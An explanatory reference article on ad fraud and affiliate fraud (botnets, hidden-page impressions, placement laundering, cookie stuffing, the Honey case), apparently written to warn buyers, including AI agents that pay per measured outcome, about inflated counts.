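# Ad fraud and bot traffic as a warning for AI agents that pay on measured outcomes

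## What does it mean to pay on a measured outcome, and which AI agents do it?

Ad fraud is the production of fake advertising events, such as views and clicks, to collect the money that advertisers pay for real ones. Much of this fake activity comes from bots, which are programs that load web pages and click on things as a person would. The fraud exists because advertisers pay largely on measured outcomes, which are counted events that each trigger a payment, and because whoever receives the payment can often inflate the count. Advertisers have faced this problem for more than two decades, and AI agents now face it too as buyers. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as browsing or paying, in pursuit of a goal that a person or firm has given it. Agents already buy goods, computing, data and advertising, and some hire people. How far the advertisers' experience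 applies to an agent depends on what it pays for and when.

### What advertisers pay for

*Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017) dates the first true banner ad to 27 October 1994, when the web magazine *HotWired* ran one for AT&T. Since about 2005, marketplaces called ad exchanges have auctioned each showing of an ad separately, usually less than 100 milliseconds before the ad appears.

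Most advertising deals charge per impression, click, action or view. An impression is one recorded display of the advertisement, and rates are quoted per thousand. Under per-click pricing, the advertiser pays only when someone follows the link. Per-action pricing requires the visitor to go on to do something named in the contract, usually buying something, registering or installing an app. Per-view pricing is used mainly for video, where a view typically counts once someone has watched for a minimum time. Platforms that share revenue with creators use view counts in much the same way.

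An advertiser can expect to spend the same amount whether it pays by the impression, the click or the sale. In a hypothetical campaign priced at $4 per thousand impressions, one impression in 500 leads to a click and one click in 50 leads to a sale. A thousand impressions therefore yield two clicks at $2 each, and the 50 clicks needed for one sale cost $100. The choice of price determines who bears the risk that nobody clicks, which is the advertiser when it pays by the impression and the publisher when it pays by the sale. It also changes how much a single fake is worth, from 0.4 cents for an impression to $2 for a click and $100 for a sale, though a sale is much harder to fake than an impression.

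### Who counts, and who gains

Every such deal has a buyer, a seller, a middleman and someone who counts the outcomes. In display advertising, the buyer is the advertiser and the seller is the publisher that shows the ad. Wang and colleagues describe several kinds of middlemen: demand-side platforms that bid for advertisers, supply-side platforms that offer publishers' space, exchanges that connect the two, and data exchanges that provide the user's history. One of these firms, the publisher, or a measurement company hired by one of the parties does the counting. The advertiser can count sales in its own shop, but impressions happen on the publisher's pages.

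Advertisers pay for these events as substitutes for what they want, which is customers they would not otherwise have had or a brand that people remember. Those results show up weeks later, offline, or never in a form that anyone could bill for, whereas a click shows up in a server log within a second. Clicks work reasonably well as a substitute for customers as long as nobody has a reason to produce clicks without customers, but paying for clicks creates that reason.

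An inflated count earns the seller money directly. It also benefits a middleman who takes a percentage of the spending, which gives the middleman less reason to look for fakes, and it can benefit people on the buyer's own side if their bonus or contract depends on a good report. The advertiser loses money, and so do honest publishers, because buyers pay less for real audiences once they start to discount for fakes. Wang and colleagues also list attacks by competitors among the sources of ad fraud. A rival who clicks on a firm's advertisements earns nothing from the clicks but uses up the firm's budget.

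### When faking pays

Whether a seller gains by faking comes down to four quantities. Let p be the payment per event, q the chance that the buyer ends up paying for a fake, c the cost of making one, and L the loss to the faker when the checks catch it. A fake brings in p with probability q and costs L with probability 1 − q, and the faker spends c either way. On average, then, faking pays when

q·p > c + (1 − q)·L

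Suppose p = $0.50, q = 0.3, c = $0.01 and L = $0.05. The left side is 0.3 × $0.50 = $0.15, and the right side is $0.01 + 0.7 × $0.05 = $0.045. Each attempt earns the faker 10.5 cents on average, even though the checks stop seven fakes in ten, so a million attempts would earn about $105,000.

Stopping 70 per cent of fakes is nowhere near enough here. Faking pays when q > (c + L)/(p + L), which with these figures is 0.06/0.55, or about 0.11. The checks would therefore have to stop roughly 89 per cent of fakes for the faker to only break even. With q still at 0.3, raising the penalty L from $0.05 to $0.20 would also bring the faker to break-even. If getting caught costs nothing beyond the lost fee, L is zero and faking pays whenever more than 2 per cent of the fakes get through.

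A low-priced event is worth faking only if the fake costs even less. The price in the invented campaign above is four tenths of a cent per impression, so a fake that costs a cent to make loses money however lax the checks are. Anyone who fakes impressions for a living therefore has to bring c, the cost of each fake, down to a small fraction of a cent, which they can do with automation.

The formula simplifies by treating the loss, L, as a fixed sum per fake, but a platform that catches a seller may close the account and withhold all the money in it, including honest earnings. L is therefore large for an established seller and close to zero for someone who can quickly open a new account. The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as writing the software, which a faker spreads over many fakes. For q, a fake counts as successful if the buyer cannot get the fee back, even if the buyer discovers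 the fake a month later.

### Four questions to ask of any paid number

The faking condition is about motive. A buyer also needs to know what to check in a number before paying on it. The four questions below are this reference's own arrangement, not an industry standard:

1. Who issued the number?
2. Did anyone alter it?
3. Did the event happen between independent parties?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

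A shop might pay a website $5 for every sale that comes through the website's link, and be billed for 200 sales one month. If the figure comes from the website's own dashboard, the shop is taking the website's word for it. If it comes from an outside firm, the shop still needs to know that nobody changed it between the log and the invoice. Metric provenance means a record that lets the shop check who produced the figure and whether it was changed, and trace the total back to particular orders. Digital signatures help a great deal with these checks.

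They do not help against a website owner who places the orders himself, through accounts in other names, and returns the goods after collecting the commission. The count is accurate and untampered with, but the shop has paid the owner for bringing in himself as a customer. Or all 200 customers may be real strangers who kept what they bought, and the shop may still have gained nothing for its $1,000, because they were already on their way to the checkout when they came across the website's link. The trade calls the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the payment incrementality.

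Software can verify a signature in milliseconds. Finding out whether two accounts belong to different people takes investigation, which often gives only a probability. Finding out what would have happened anyway generally takes an experiment, such as withholding an advertisement from a random group and comparing what that group buys with what everyone else buys.

### The agents that now spend money

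The clearest case of paying first is an agent that buys data or computing one request at a time. Many do this through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request, usually in a dollar-backed digital coin. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces one exchange on a small test server. The agent requests a word-counting tool, and the server rejects the request and returns the price, the coin and the address to pay. The agent sends the request again with a signed authorisation for that amount, about a tenth of a cent. The server then returns a success response with a notice of settlement, though the test only simulated the transfer.

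Payment in that exchange doesn't depend on whether the answer is any good. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, points out that a settled transfer shows only that the money moved, so a provider can collect a valid payment for a wrong answer or for none. Usually no person checks the purchase either. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes developers who load a wallet and let the agent spend from it without approving each payment, mostly for sums under ten cents. *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has since added budget and time controls to its own agent payments. A budget cap limits how much a bad seller can take, but it doesn't show whether the seller delivered anything.

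Personal agents also pay first, but their users have more recourse. Meta released one called Muse on 8 September 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to the company's earnings call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) describes the checkout. Muse has to ask the user before it completes a purchase. Link, a wallet from the payment firm Stripe, then generates a card that works only for that transaction. Link's protections cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. Its help page gives the limits in pounds, such as £500 for damage, loss or theft, although Muse launched only in the United States.

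OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, can also make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan, and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the agent noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checking the shop's price-match policy, and starting a refund request once the user approves. These are ordinary retail purchases, in which the user pays when ordering and any dispute comes afterwards.

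Muse does involve an outcome payment, made by the shop. Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse has helped them complete a sale, which is a per-action price. Meta would be selling the referral while acting as the intermediary between shopper and shop, and unless someone else counted the sales, it would also decide which ones Muse had "helped" with. The rule for assigning that credit is called attribution, and purchases of $200 are large enough to give the parties a reason to dispute it.

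Agents that buy advertising are the clearest case of agents that pay on measured outcomes, because they adopt the pricing of the market they buy in. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system that receives a campaign brief, then checks what space is available, looks at audience segments and negotiates a price. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) recounts a smaller example, a Mastercard demonstration from October in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The agent spends the money on images, music and a script as well as on the platforms' charges. Such an agent may pay according to one count and use another to decide where to spend next. Wang and colleagues note that advertisers buy impressions to maximise clicks or conversions (the actions they want people to take), so a seller can profit from faking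 either count.

So far this is mostly experimental. *Industry Coalition Ushers in Age of Agent-to-Agent Trading* (Cross-Kovoor, 2025) reports that a group of advertising firms launched a shared standard for such agents, the Ad Context Protocol, in October 2025. Eleven months later, the technology chief of the ad firm Adform said that neither the protocol nor its rival was running at scale (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). *Call my agent* (IBC, October 2026) also describes an industry focused more on trials and efficiencies than on full autonomy.

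Agents also hire people. On marketplaces such as RentAHuman, an agent can post a paid task, for example to photograph a shopfront or collect a parcel. A fee for completing the task is a payment on a measured outcome, with only one outcome to count. The agent can't check the work in person, so unless it pays someone else to do so, its evidence that the job is done will be a photograph or message from the worker who is waiting to be paid.

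## How are ad views and clicks faked, and how much has been measured?

To make money from a fake click, someone has to produce it and then sell it to an advertiser as the click of an interested customer. The operators of ZeroAccess did both on a large scale with a botnet, a network of infected computers that they controlled without the owners' knowledge. In August 2013 the security firm Symantec estimated that the botnet contained more than 1.9 million machines. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess*, by Pearce, Dave and colleagues, traces how advertisers came to be charged for its clicks.

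### The path of one fake click

ZeroAccess produced clicks in two ways. In the simpler one, an infected computer opened a web page in a hidden browser window, found an ad and followed the link. The other method, which the researchers named Serpent, used the computer owner's own clicks. If the owner searched for running shoes, for example, the malware sent the query to the botnet's server and got back links to related ads. When the owner clicked on an ordinary search result, the malware opened an advertiser's page instead. Some owners probably didn't notice, and a few may have bought something from the advertiser.

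In both cases, an ad network (a firm that places advertisers' ads on many websites) had to credit the click to a site it would pay. Search engines run such networks, and they typically keep 30 per cent of the price of a click and pay the rest to the partner site that showed the ad. Some partners pass the ads on to smaller sites for a cut, and those sites can pass them on again. The search engine pays only the partner it has a contract with, and often never learns that the smaller sites exist.

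Suppose the advertiser pays 20 cents for a click and every firm in the chain passes on 70 per cent. The search engine pays its partner 14 cents, the partner pays a reseller 9.8 cents, and the reseller pays just under 7 cents to the site that supplied the fake click. The later shares are invented, because the firms negotiate them in private. The three firms in the middle keep about 13 cents, which they would lose if anyone exposed the click. A reseller can also mix fake clicks with honest traffic from small sites, so that the mixture looks legitimate to the firm above it. Pearce and colleagues followed some clicks through as many as 13 domains. In *Ad Networks a Digital Paradise for Cyber-Criminals, Researchers Find* (Lemos, 2014), Vern Paxson, one of the researchers, described the system as "sort of beautifully designed in a way to launder identity and provenance".

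Ad networks have a partial defence called smart pricing, which lowers the price of clicks from sites whose visitors rarely buy. For example, two sites might each send an advertiser 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy something. If one site adds 100 fake clicks, its sales per click fall from 10 to 5 per cent. The network then halves the price of that site's clicks, so the advertiser pays the same per sale at both sites.

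Serpent may have been an attempt to get around this, since it delivered real people who might buy. Sellers with more Serpent traffic had somewhat better sales rates, but they still did badly overall, with rates as low as a third of those in a random sample of other sellers. The network discounted their clicks, but even then the clicks cost advertisers 10 to 30 cents each.

### What the takedown revealed

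On 5 December 2013 Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that directed the clicking, which let the researchers check whose traffic collapsed at that hour. Sellers whose traffic did had quite possibly been supplying ZeroAccess clicks. Within hours the operators sent out a replacement program that restarted part of the clicking, which gave the researchers a second chance to check. The next day the operators stopped all of it with another update, which contained the words "WHITE FLAG". They started again in March 2014.

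A large ad network gave the team its click records for the nine days around the seizure, drawn from more than ten terabytes of raw logs. The records showed how many clicks each seller supplied per hour, and from which blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. To find which blocks contained infected machines, the team used a list from a partner that had crawled the network those machines used to communicate with each other. The malware also looked up 12 domain names for no apparent reason. Half of them were unregistered, so the team registered them and logged the look-ups as a second source. Comparing the two sources showed that the crawl had found only about 60 per cent of the botnet.

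The team then searched for sellers with many infected blocks and a sharp drop at the time of the seizure. A standard statistical test for sudden drops was of limited use because it also flagged many sellers on ordinary days, when campaigns had ended or budgets had run out. Combining the signals left about 2,000 suspects. The team inspected each by hand and was confident about 54.

Those 54 sellers supplied more than 100,000 clicks a day. The researchers doubled this figure to allow for the suspects they couldn't confirm, many of which were too small to judge or mixed ZeroAccess clicks with others. They then multiplied by five to allow for other ad networks, because only 367 of the 1,766 click paths they had traced from the botnet's server ran through their partner. This gave a million clicks a day, which at 10 cents each, the low end of the price range, meant advertisers were losing about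 $100,000 a day.

Nine tenths of those clicks were extrapolated. The doubling was a judgement, and the factor of five came from a small sample of shopping searches that covered only Serpent. The mix of networks might have differed for other searches or locations. Pearce and colleagues call the result a "best guess", and they could not tell how much of the money reached the botnet's owners. An earlier estimate by the security firm Sophos, up to $2.7 million a month, is nearly the same per day.

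### A botnet that faked views

*Financial Lower Bounds of Online Advertising Abuse*, by Chen, Kintis and colleagues, gives a much larger figure, from a study of a botnet called TDSS/TDL4 that mainly faked impressions. The researchers had no records from an ad network, so they used a large American internet provider's records of how often computers had looked up the domain names of the botnet's servers.

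Security firms had taken over some of those names and recorded what the infected machines sent when they connected. That allowed Chen and colleagues to estimate how many fake views went with each look-up, and to calculate the loss as

loss = R × ζ × p × (μ / 1,000) × CPM

R is the number of look-ups, 1.2 billion in all. ζ (zeta) is the number of connections to the botnet's servers per look-up, taken as 27.62. The variable p is the share of connections that requested ads to display, 99.13 per cent. The variable μ is the number of ads per request, set at 5 because that was the lowest number on record, although some requests returned 50. CPM is the advertiser's price per thousand impressions. These numbers give about 164 billion fake views, so the published total of $346 million implies a price of about $2.10 per thousand. The loss averages $340,000 a day over 1,018 days, with a peak of $1.97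 million on 7 January 2012.

Chen and colleagues present this as a lower bound, and several of their choices do lower the estimate. The provider's customers made up less than 15 per cent of the botnet, and the researchers left out domain names they weren't sure of. But they also assumed that advertisers paid for every fake view, which raises it. They acknowledge that they couldn't find out how many fake views the ad firms had caught. In their example, if only 30 per cent got past the filters, the loss would be about $104 million.

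The value used for ζ, 27.62, is also puzzling. The paper defines ζ as connections divided by look-ups, and for this provider it reports about 155.8 million connections and 28.8 million look-ups, which gives 5.4. The paper calls 27.62 a mean but does not explain what it averages. A mean of separate ratios can be far above the ratio of the totals if a few machines or days have very high values, but the ratio of the totals seems the more natural choice for scaling up a total number of look-ups. Using 5.4 lowers the loss from $346 million to about $68 million, so the $346 million is better treated as an estimate than as a minimum.

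Most of the $346 million would have gone to legitimate businesses. Chen and colleagues asked the technology chief of a large demand-side platform how the industry typically divides an advertiser's dollar. On that split, demand-side platforms would have kept 45 per cent, ad networks 32 per cent and ad exchanges 16 per cent. The remaining 7 per cent, about $24 million, would have gone to the botnet's operators and their affiliates.

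The researchers estimate that the operators spent between $44,000 and $260,000 on servers over four years. Even the higher figure works out to less than two ten-thousandths of a cent per fake view, not counting whatever they spent on infecting the computers. A seller with costs that low can make money even if the checks stop nearly all of the fake views.

Chen and colleagues report that the US Department of Justice charged the operators of a similar botnet, DNSChanger, with stealing about $14 million over two years, and that Estonia extradited one of them to face the charges in New York. If the operators kept a share as small as the 7 per cent above, advertisers would have paid many times more than the $14 million the operators allegedly took.

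### Hidden pages and false addresses

Fake views can also come from uninfected computers. For *Impression Fraud in Online Advertising via Pay-Per-View Networks* (2013), Springborn and Barford built three decoy news sites and bought visits to them. They found 34 sellers and ordered from five, at $1.20 to $4.00 per thousand visits. In total, they ordered 110,000 visits for about $230, and the sites recorded just over 69,000 impressions.

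Pay-per-view networks were loading the decoy sites as hidden pages on other people's screens. These networks pay ordinary websites to add code that opens other pages underneath the one the visitor asked for. The hidden page often sits in a frame of zero size, along with as many as ten others. The visit looks real to an advertiser because it comes from a real person with a real browser in the right country, but that person never sees the ad. Springborn and Barford signed up with one such network, InfinityAds, which quoted websites $1.80 per thousand for running its code.

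A website owner pays between 0.12 and 0.4 cents for each of these visits. The decoy pages had room for four ads, which would bring in 0.4 cents per visit if advertisers paid $1 per thousand impressions. Middlemen would take a share of that, so only the cheaper traffic would be worth buying. At $4 per thousand, even the most expensive traffic would be profitable. Springborn and Barford's slides, *Fraudulent Activity in Online Advertising* (2013), list prices for other methods, from $12 per 10,000 views for simple scripts to as much as $100 per 10,000 for botnets, which can also click and appear to come from a chosen place.

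To estimate the size of the problem, Springborn and Barford searched a public crawl of the web for the code of a few pay-per-view networks and found it on tens of thousands of sites. Combining this with estimates of those sites' traffic, they put the total at 500 million invalid impressions a day, costing advertisers $180 million a year, or about $1 per thousand impressions. They didn't observe these impressions and had no billing records to show how many of them advertisers paid for. Barford also had a commercial interest in the subject as co-founder of the ad-security firm MdotLabs, according to MarTech's *How Pay-Per-View Networks Cost Advertisers $180 Million A Year In Impression Fraud*.

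A seller can also count ad views correctly but lie about where they happened. Kline, Cahn and Barford (2022), in *Placement Laundering and the Complexities of Attribution in Online Advertising*, use the term "placement laundering" for passing off cheap ad space as space on a better site. They give $10 per thousand impressions as a possible price on a prestigious site and one cent on a poor one, so misreporting the site can multiply the price a thousandfold. Placement laundering can also hide a site where advertisers refuse to appear. In one scheme, ads that ran on adult sites were reported as running on sites about home repair and gardening.

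This works because advertisers usually can't see the page their ad is on. The ad loads in a frame, often inside several other frames, and for security reasons browsers stop code in one site's frame from reading the address of another site's page. The advertiser has to rely on the address that the firms in between pass along. Kline and colleagues looked at five billion impressions from one day and found that the recorded source for about a third of them was another ad server, not the website where the ad appeared.

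In 2015, Kline and colleagues found code that opened hidden frames and auctioned the ad space in each under a web address picked at random from a list that included forbes.com. A more elaborate scheme in January 2016 affected between one and five million ad impressions a day. It interfered with SafeFrame, the industry's standard container for ads, so that measurement code running inside it reported false addresses. The industry has since introduced ads.txt, a public list of the firms allowed to sell a site's ad space, but Kline and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee protection against laundering, the practice of disguising where an ad runs.

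The researchers, who worked at the measurement firm comScore, also developed a way to find schemes that nobody had reported. Large publishers host their sites with one or two established providers, so when the names of 20 or more well-known sites lead to a single unfamiliar internet address, something is probably wrong. Using March 2018 data from monitoring software on the computers of two million volunteers, they identified five separate schemes.

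One of the five was Hyphbot. Press reports in November 2017 put it at 500,000 infected machines and a cost to the industry of $500,000 a day. Kline and colleagues put its volume at 250,000 impressions a day, which would cost advertisers $2,500 a day even at $10 per thousand. The two cost figures differ by a factor of 200, but they could both be right, since the operators may have cut back after the publicity and comScore measured only the campaigns that carried its code.

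### Apps that click on their own ads

On phones, the app that shows an ad can also fake the click. *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looked for apps that imitate human tapping closely enough to get past checks on click patterns. Some vary the time and position of their fake taps. Others wait until a person taps an ad and then add a second tap, so the fake taps follow that person's habits.

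Because such clicks look normal from outside, the researchers analysed the apps' code. They scanned the 10,000 top-rated apps in Google Play and as many in Huawei's store. Their program flagged 166, and they confirmed 157 by hand. Together, those 157 had more than 1.2 billion downloads, and 118 were still available in late March 2021. The scan could miss apps that fetched all their instructions from a server, so the true number may be higher.

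Many of the developers may not have known about the fake clicks, since in 131 of the 157 apps they came from an advertising kit, a ready-made package of code that developers add to their apps to show ads. One kit registered a second click whenever a user tapped an ad, and its maker removed that code in November 2020. Kits were involved less often among less popular apps. The program flagged 584 of 100,000 apps picked at random from Google Play, and only about 15 per cent of those cases involved a kit.

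Zhu and colleagues didn't estimate what the apps cost advertisers, and download counts are a poor guide to that cost because people delete apps or rarely open them. More recently, MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) reports a rapid rise in mobile ad fraud and says advertising executives want Apple, Google, Microsoft and other app-store owners to do more about it.

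### Why the industry totals are so much larger

Totals for the whole market are much larger. Zhu and colleagues cite a figure of $42 billion for 2019 from Juniper Research, a market-research firm. They describe it in one place as the loss from fraud in online, mobile and in-app advertising, and in another as the loss from click fraud alone. The table compares this figure with the three research estimates, converted to yearly rates.

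| Source | What it covers | Loss per year | How the figure was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | ZeroAccess, late 2013 | $37 million | Clicks from 54 sellers, scaled up tenfold |
| Chen and colleagues | Part of TDSS/TDL4, 2011–2013 | $124 million | Look-ups at one internet provider, with every view paid for |
| Springborn and Barford | A few pay-per-view networks, about 2013 | $180 million | Sites carrying the code, combined with traffic estimates |
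| Juniper Research, cited by Zhu and colleagues | The whole market, 2019 | $42 billion | Market-wide estimate |

The three research estimates add up to about $340 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Juniper's total. Part of the gap arises because the market grew between 2013 and 2019, and because the researchers could count only schemes that had already been discovered. They also saw only part of those schemes. By Chen and colleagues' figures, TDSS/TDL4 cost advertisers an average of $616,000 a day through one provider's customers before security firms began taking over its domain names. If those customers were 15 per cent of the botnet and the rest behaved the same way, the whole botnet cost about $1.5 billion a year. Using 5.4 for ζ, whose value is uncertain, reduces that to about $300 million.

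Multiplying an estimated fraud rate by everything advertisers spend is a simple way to produce a total on the scale of $42 billion. Adding up known botnets does not give a figure that large. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which 10 to 15 per cent of pay-per-click traffic was not authentic. American online advertising came to $40.1 billion in the first half of 2017, according to industry figures that Kline and colleagues quote. Applying the rate to a full year at that level gives $8 billion to $12 billion for the United States alone.

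This method is weak because a tenth of the clicks need not cost a tenth of the money. Pearce and colleagues cite an estimate that as much as 10 per cent of ad clicks were fraudulent, but they put the potential cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Online advertising was then bringing in more than $20 billion every six months, so a tenth of the spending would have been about $4 billion a year. Ad networks don't bill for the fake clicks they catch, and smart pricing lowers the price of many they miss. Counting every fake click at full price therefore gives a total that is much too high, but counting only what criminals received leaves out the middlemen's share.

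Many of the people who produce these numbers also sell measurement services or fraud protection, so they benefit from a large total. Ad networks have the opposite interest, and they hold the records showing which clicks they billed for and which they refunded. The network that helped Pearce and colleagues let them publish parts of its click data only in relative terms. Even one network's complete records would not show how the firms further down the chain divided the money.

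## Does paying only for completed sales stop the fraud?

A merchant can avoid paying for worthless clicks by paying only when somebody buys something. Merchants usually do this through affiliates, third parties such as bloggers, review sites and coupon sites, who earn a commission on each sale credited to them. This once looked safe. Edelman and Brandi (2014) note in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* that *The Economist* called it "the holy grail of online advertising" in 2005, and that the affiliate network Commission Junction advertised it as low risk. Merchants took on thousands of affiliates they had never met, many with few assets and no reputation, because an affiliate who sold nothing would earn nothing.

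The merchant knows that a sale is real, because it ships the goods and collects the money, but it doesn't know why the customer came. An affiliate can exploit this by finding people who are about to buy anyway and making the merchant's records show that the affiliate sent them. This costs the affiliate almost nothing, whereas faking a sale would require someone to buy something.

### How merchants credit a sale

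Most merchants use last-click attribution, which pays the affiliate whose link the shopper clicked last. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the browser extension Honey, describes how it works:

1. Each affiliate gets links to the merchant's site that contain the affiliate's own ID.
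2. When a shopper clicks one, the site stores that ID in a cookie, a small piece of data kept in the shopper's browser.
3. If the shopper later clicks another affiliate's link to the same merchant, the new ID replaces the old one.
4. At checkout, the merchant reads the stored ID and credits that affiliate with the whole commission.

Suppose a shopper reads a long review of a $500 camera on Monday and follows the reviewer's link to the shop. On Tuesday she clicks a coupon site's link to the same shop and buys the camera. At 8 per cent commission, the coupon site gets $40 and the reviewer gets nothing. If she had waited to buy until the cookies that recorded both clicks expired, the shop would have kept the $40.

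Affiliates therefore compete for the last click before a sale. Edelman (2026), in *Reactivation Violations by Wildfire Shopping Extensions*, tested cashback browser extensions that run on software from a firm called Wildfire. When a shopper who had accepted cashback then clicked another affiliate's link, the extension opened a window inviting her to "reactivate" the offer. Clicking it restored the extension's ID in place of the other affiliate's.

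Last-click attribution works less well when a merchant belongs to two networks, because neither network normally sees clicks on the other's links. Each reports its own last click, and the merchant may pay two commissions on one sale. Edelman found 527 merchants that used both ShopMy, a platform for online creators, and another network, and so could be affected. ShopMy had advised merchants to cancel the duplicate commission at the other network, regardless of which click came last.

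### Claiming credit through a hidden page

The merchant's server receives only a browser's request for a page, made through a link with an affiliate's ID in it. The request generally doesn't show whether a person meant to go there. Cookie stuffing exploits this by making the browser load an affiliate link the shopper never chose to follow.

Snyder and Kanich describe the common methods in *No Please, After You*. A fraudster can add an invisible frame to his own web page, or to one he has hacked, and have the frame load the affiliate link. Others use scripts that redirect the browser, or malware that opens the merchant's page in the background. In every case, the shopper's browser has to visit the link, because otherwise no ID reaches the merchant.

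The method pays best with shops that almost everyone uses. Suppose one visitor in 500 to the fraudster's page happens to buy from a large retailer while the cookie lasts, and the commission averages $3. The fraudster then earns an average of 0.6 cents per stuffed browser, more than the 0.4 cents an impression cost in the earlier example of a $4 campaign. The fraudster can also stuff cookies for several retailers at once.

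A merchant that looks into these sales finds nothing odd about them. Edelman describes a case from October 2025 in which adware, advertising software on the shopper's own computer, sent people who were already visiting the electronics shop Newegg back there through an affiliate link. The customers were real, and their order sizes and returns were average. If Newegg had phoned them, they would have confirmed their purchases.

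To find out how common stuffing was, Snyder and Kanich searched a large American university's web traffic from January and February 2014, about 2.3 billion requests, for links belonging to 166 affiliate programmes. They reconstructed the pages that led up to each link, labelled 1,141 browsing sessions by hand, and then wrote a simple test to label the rest. The test marked a referral as fraudulent if the browser spent less than two seconds on the referring page, then less than two seconds on the retailer's site, and the referring site didn't offer an encrypted connection. It matched the hand labels 93.3 per cent of the time.

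Almost all of the activity involved Amazon, where the researchers flagged 38 per cent of affiliates. Across all the programmes, flagged affiliates got credit for only 18 per cent of the purchases that would have earned someone a commission (174 of 963). The researchers mostly had to count items added to a shopping cart as purchases, because the checkout pages were encrypted.

The 38 per cent figure for fraudulent affiliates may be too high, because a single flagged referral was enough to mark an affiliate as fraudulent, and one person can hold several IDs. The share of referrals that were fraudulent, about 18 per cent, is more likely too low. The test wrongly passed 5.2 per cent of referrals and wrongly flagged only 1.5 per cent. If those error rates held throughout, the true share was nearer 22 per cent.

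None of the shoppers in the 174 cases had followed an honest affiliate's link in the previous 24 hours, so the stuffers were taking money from the retailer, which would otherwise have paid no commission, rather than from other affiliates. A sample this small could miss theft from other affiliates if it happened in one or two per cent of cases, and the researchers expected to find some in a larger sample.

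### eBay's two best-paid affiliates

The largest known case of cookie stuffing involved Shawn Hogan, who ran a network that placed banner ads on other people's websites. Hogan changed the network's code so that when someone viewed one of those websites, their browser also requested eBay's home page, and eBay responded by setting a cookie with Hogan's ID. Edelman and Brandi take these details from his indictment and eBay's lawsuit.

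eBay was then paying affiliates as much as $35 for a new user who registered and bid on something within 30 days. It also paid up to 75 per cent of its own revenue from what a referred user bought in the first week, or roughly 12 per cent of the purchase price. Hogan received more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007, which made him eBay's highest-paid affiliate. Brian Dunning, the second-highest, received more than $5 million and faced similar charges. According to the indictment, Hogan's referrals were worthless, because the people he "referred" would have come to eBay anyway.

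To avoid investigators, both men tried not to stuff computers near the offices of eBay and Commission Junction, the network that tracked eBay's affiliates. Hogan also told the FBI that he stuffed each internet address only once, so an investigator who noticed something odd couldn't reproduce it. Hogan pleaded guilty in December 2012 and Dunning in April 2013, and both went to jail. Edelman, who says he caught them and reported them to eBay, is now chief scientist at VPT, a firm that sells fraud monitoring to merchants.

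Good sales figures had made the two men look like eBay's most valuable partners. Growth figures similarly misled the network LinkShare, which three times in a row had to take back an award for its fastest-growing affiliates because the winner had been stuffing cookies. A buyer who gives the largest rewards to the affiliates with the most credited sales may therefore be giving them to cookie stuffers.

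Affiliates can also fake a sale if the merchant counts it too early. Edelman and Brandi recount how the brothers Andrew and Allen Chiu placed 4,000 orders worth about $23.7 million with the retailer Nordstrom in 2010 and 2011. Nordstrom had banned them, so they knew it would cancel the orders. It did, but still paid a rebate site about $2 million in commission, of which the brothers received $1.1 million. Each received a two-year prison sentence. Holding back the commission until the return period ended would have prevented this fraud but not Hogan's, because his customers kept what they bought.

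### Honey and the fight over the last click

Honey is a free browser extension that PayPal bought for $4 billion in 2020. It looks for coupons when a shopper reaches the checkout, so it is ideally placed to be the last affiliate. A group of online creators is suing PayPal, alleging that when a shopper clicks on Honey's pop-up, Honey opens a hidden tab for a couple of seconds and replaces the creator's ID with its own. They say that until at least December 2024, Honey did this even when it had found no coupon and the shopper had only closed the pop-up.

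Affiliate networks have had rules against this since 2002. If another affiliate has already sent the shopper, an extension must "stand down", meaning it may not show its own link. Edelman examined Honey's code in late 2025 with the journalist behind the YouTube channel MegaLag, and concluded that Honey followed the rule only when the user seemed likely to be checking for compliance. The signs included having earned few reward points and having a cookie that showed a login to an affiliate network's website, as a professional tester would have.

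He tested this by intercepting messages from Honey's server and changing the number of points in them. With few points on the account, Honey stood down. When he changed the number to tens of thousands, Honey showed its offer despite the rule. When he then logged in to an affiliate network's site and changed nothing else, Honey stood down again.

PayPal replied in January 2026 that the code dated from before it bought Honey, affected less than 0.1 per cent of Honey's traffic and no longer had any effect. Edelman answers that someone had kept updating the settings. In June 2022 most merchants' settings let Honey ignore the rule without requiring any points, while by October 2025 the usual threshold was 65,000 points, worth $650. PPC Land's *Honey loses 7,000 merchants as judge lets creator lawsuit proceed* (2026) reports MegaLag's objection that PayPal's percentage means little without a date.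 A share measured under the strict 2025 settings would not show how many shoppers the earlier settings affected.

In an early ruling on 21 November 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) reports that she did so because the complaint didn't establish that the creators' contracts entitled them to the commissions. PayPal had argued that any harm came from the last-click rule, which it doesn't control.

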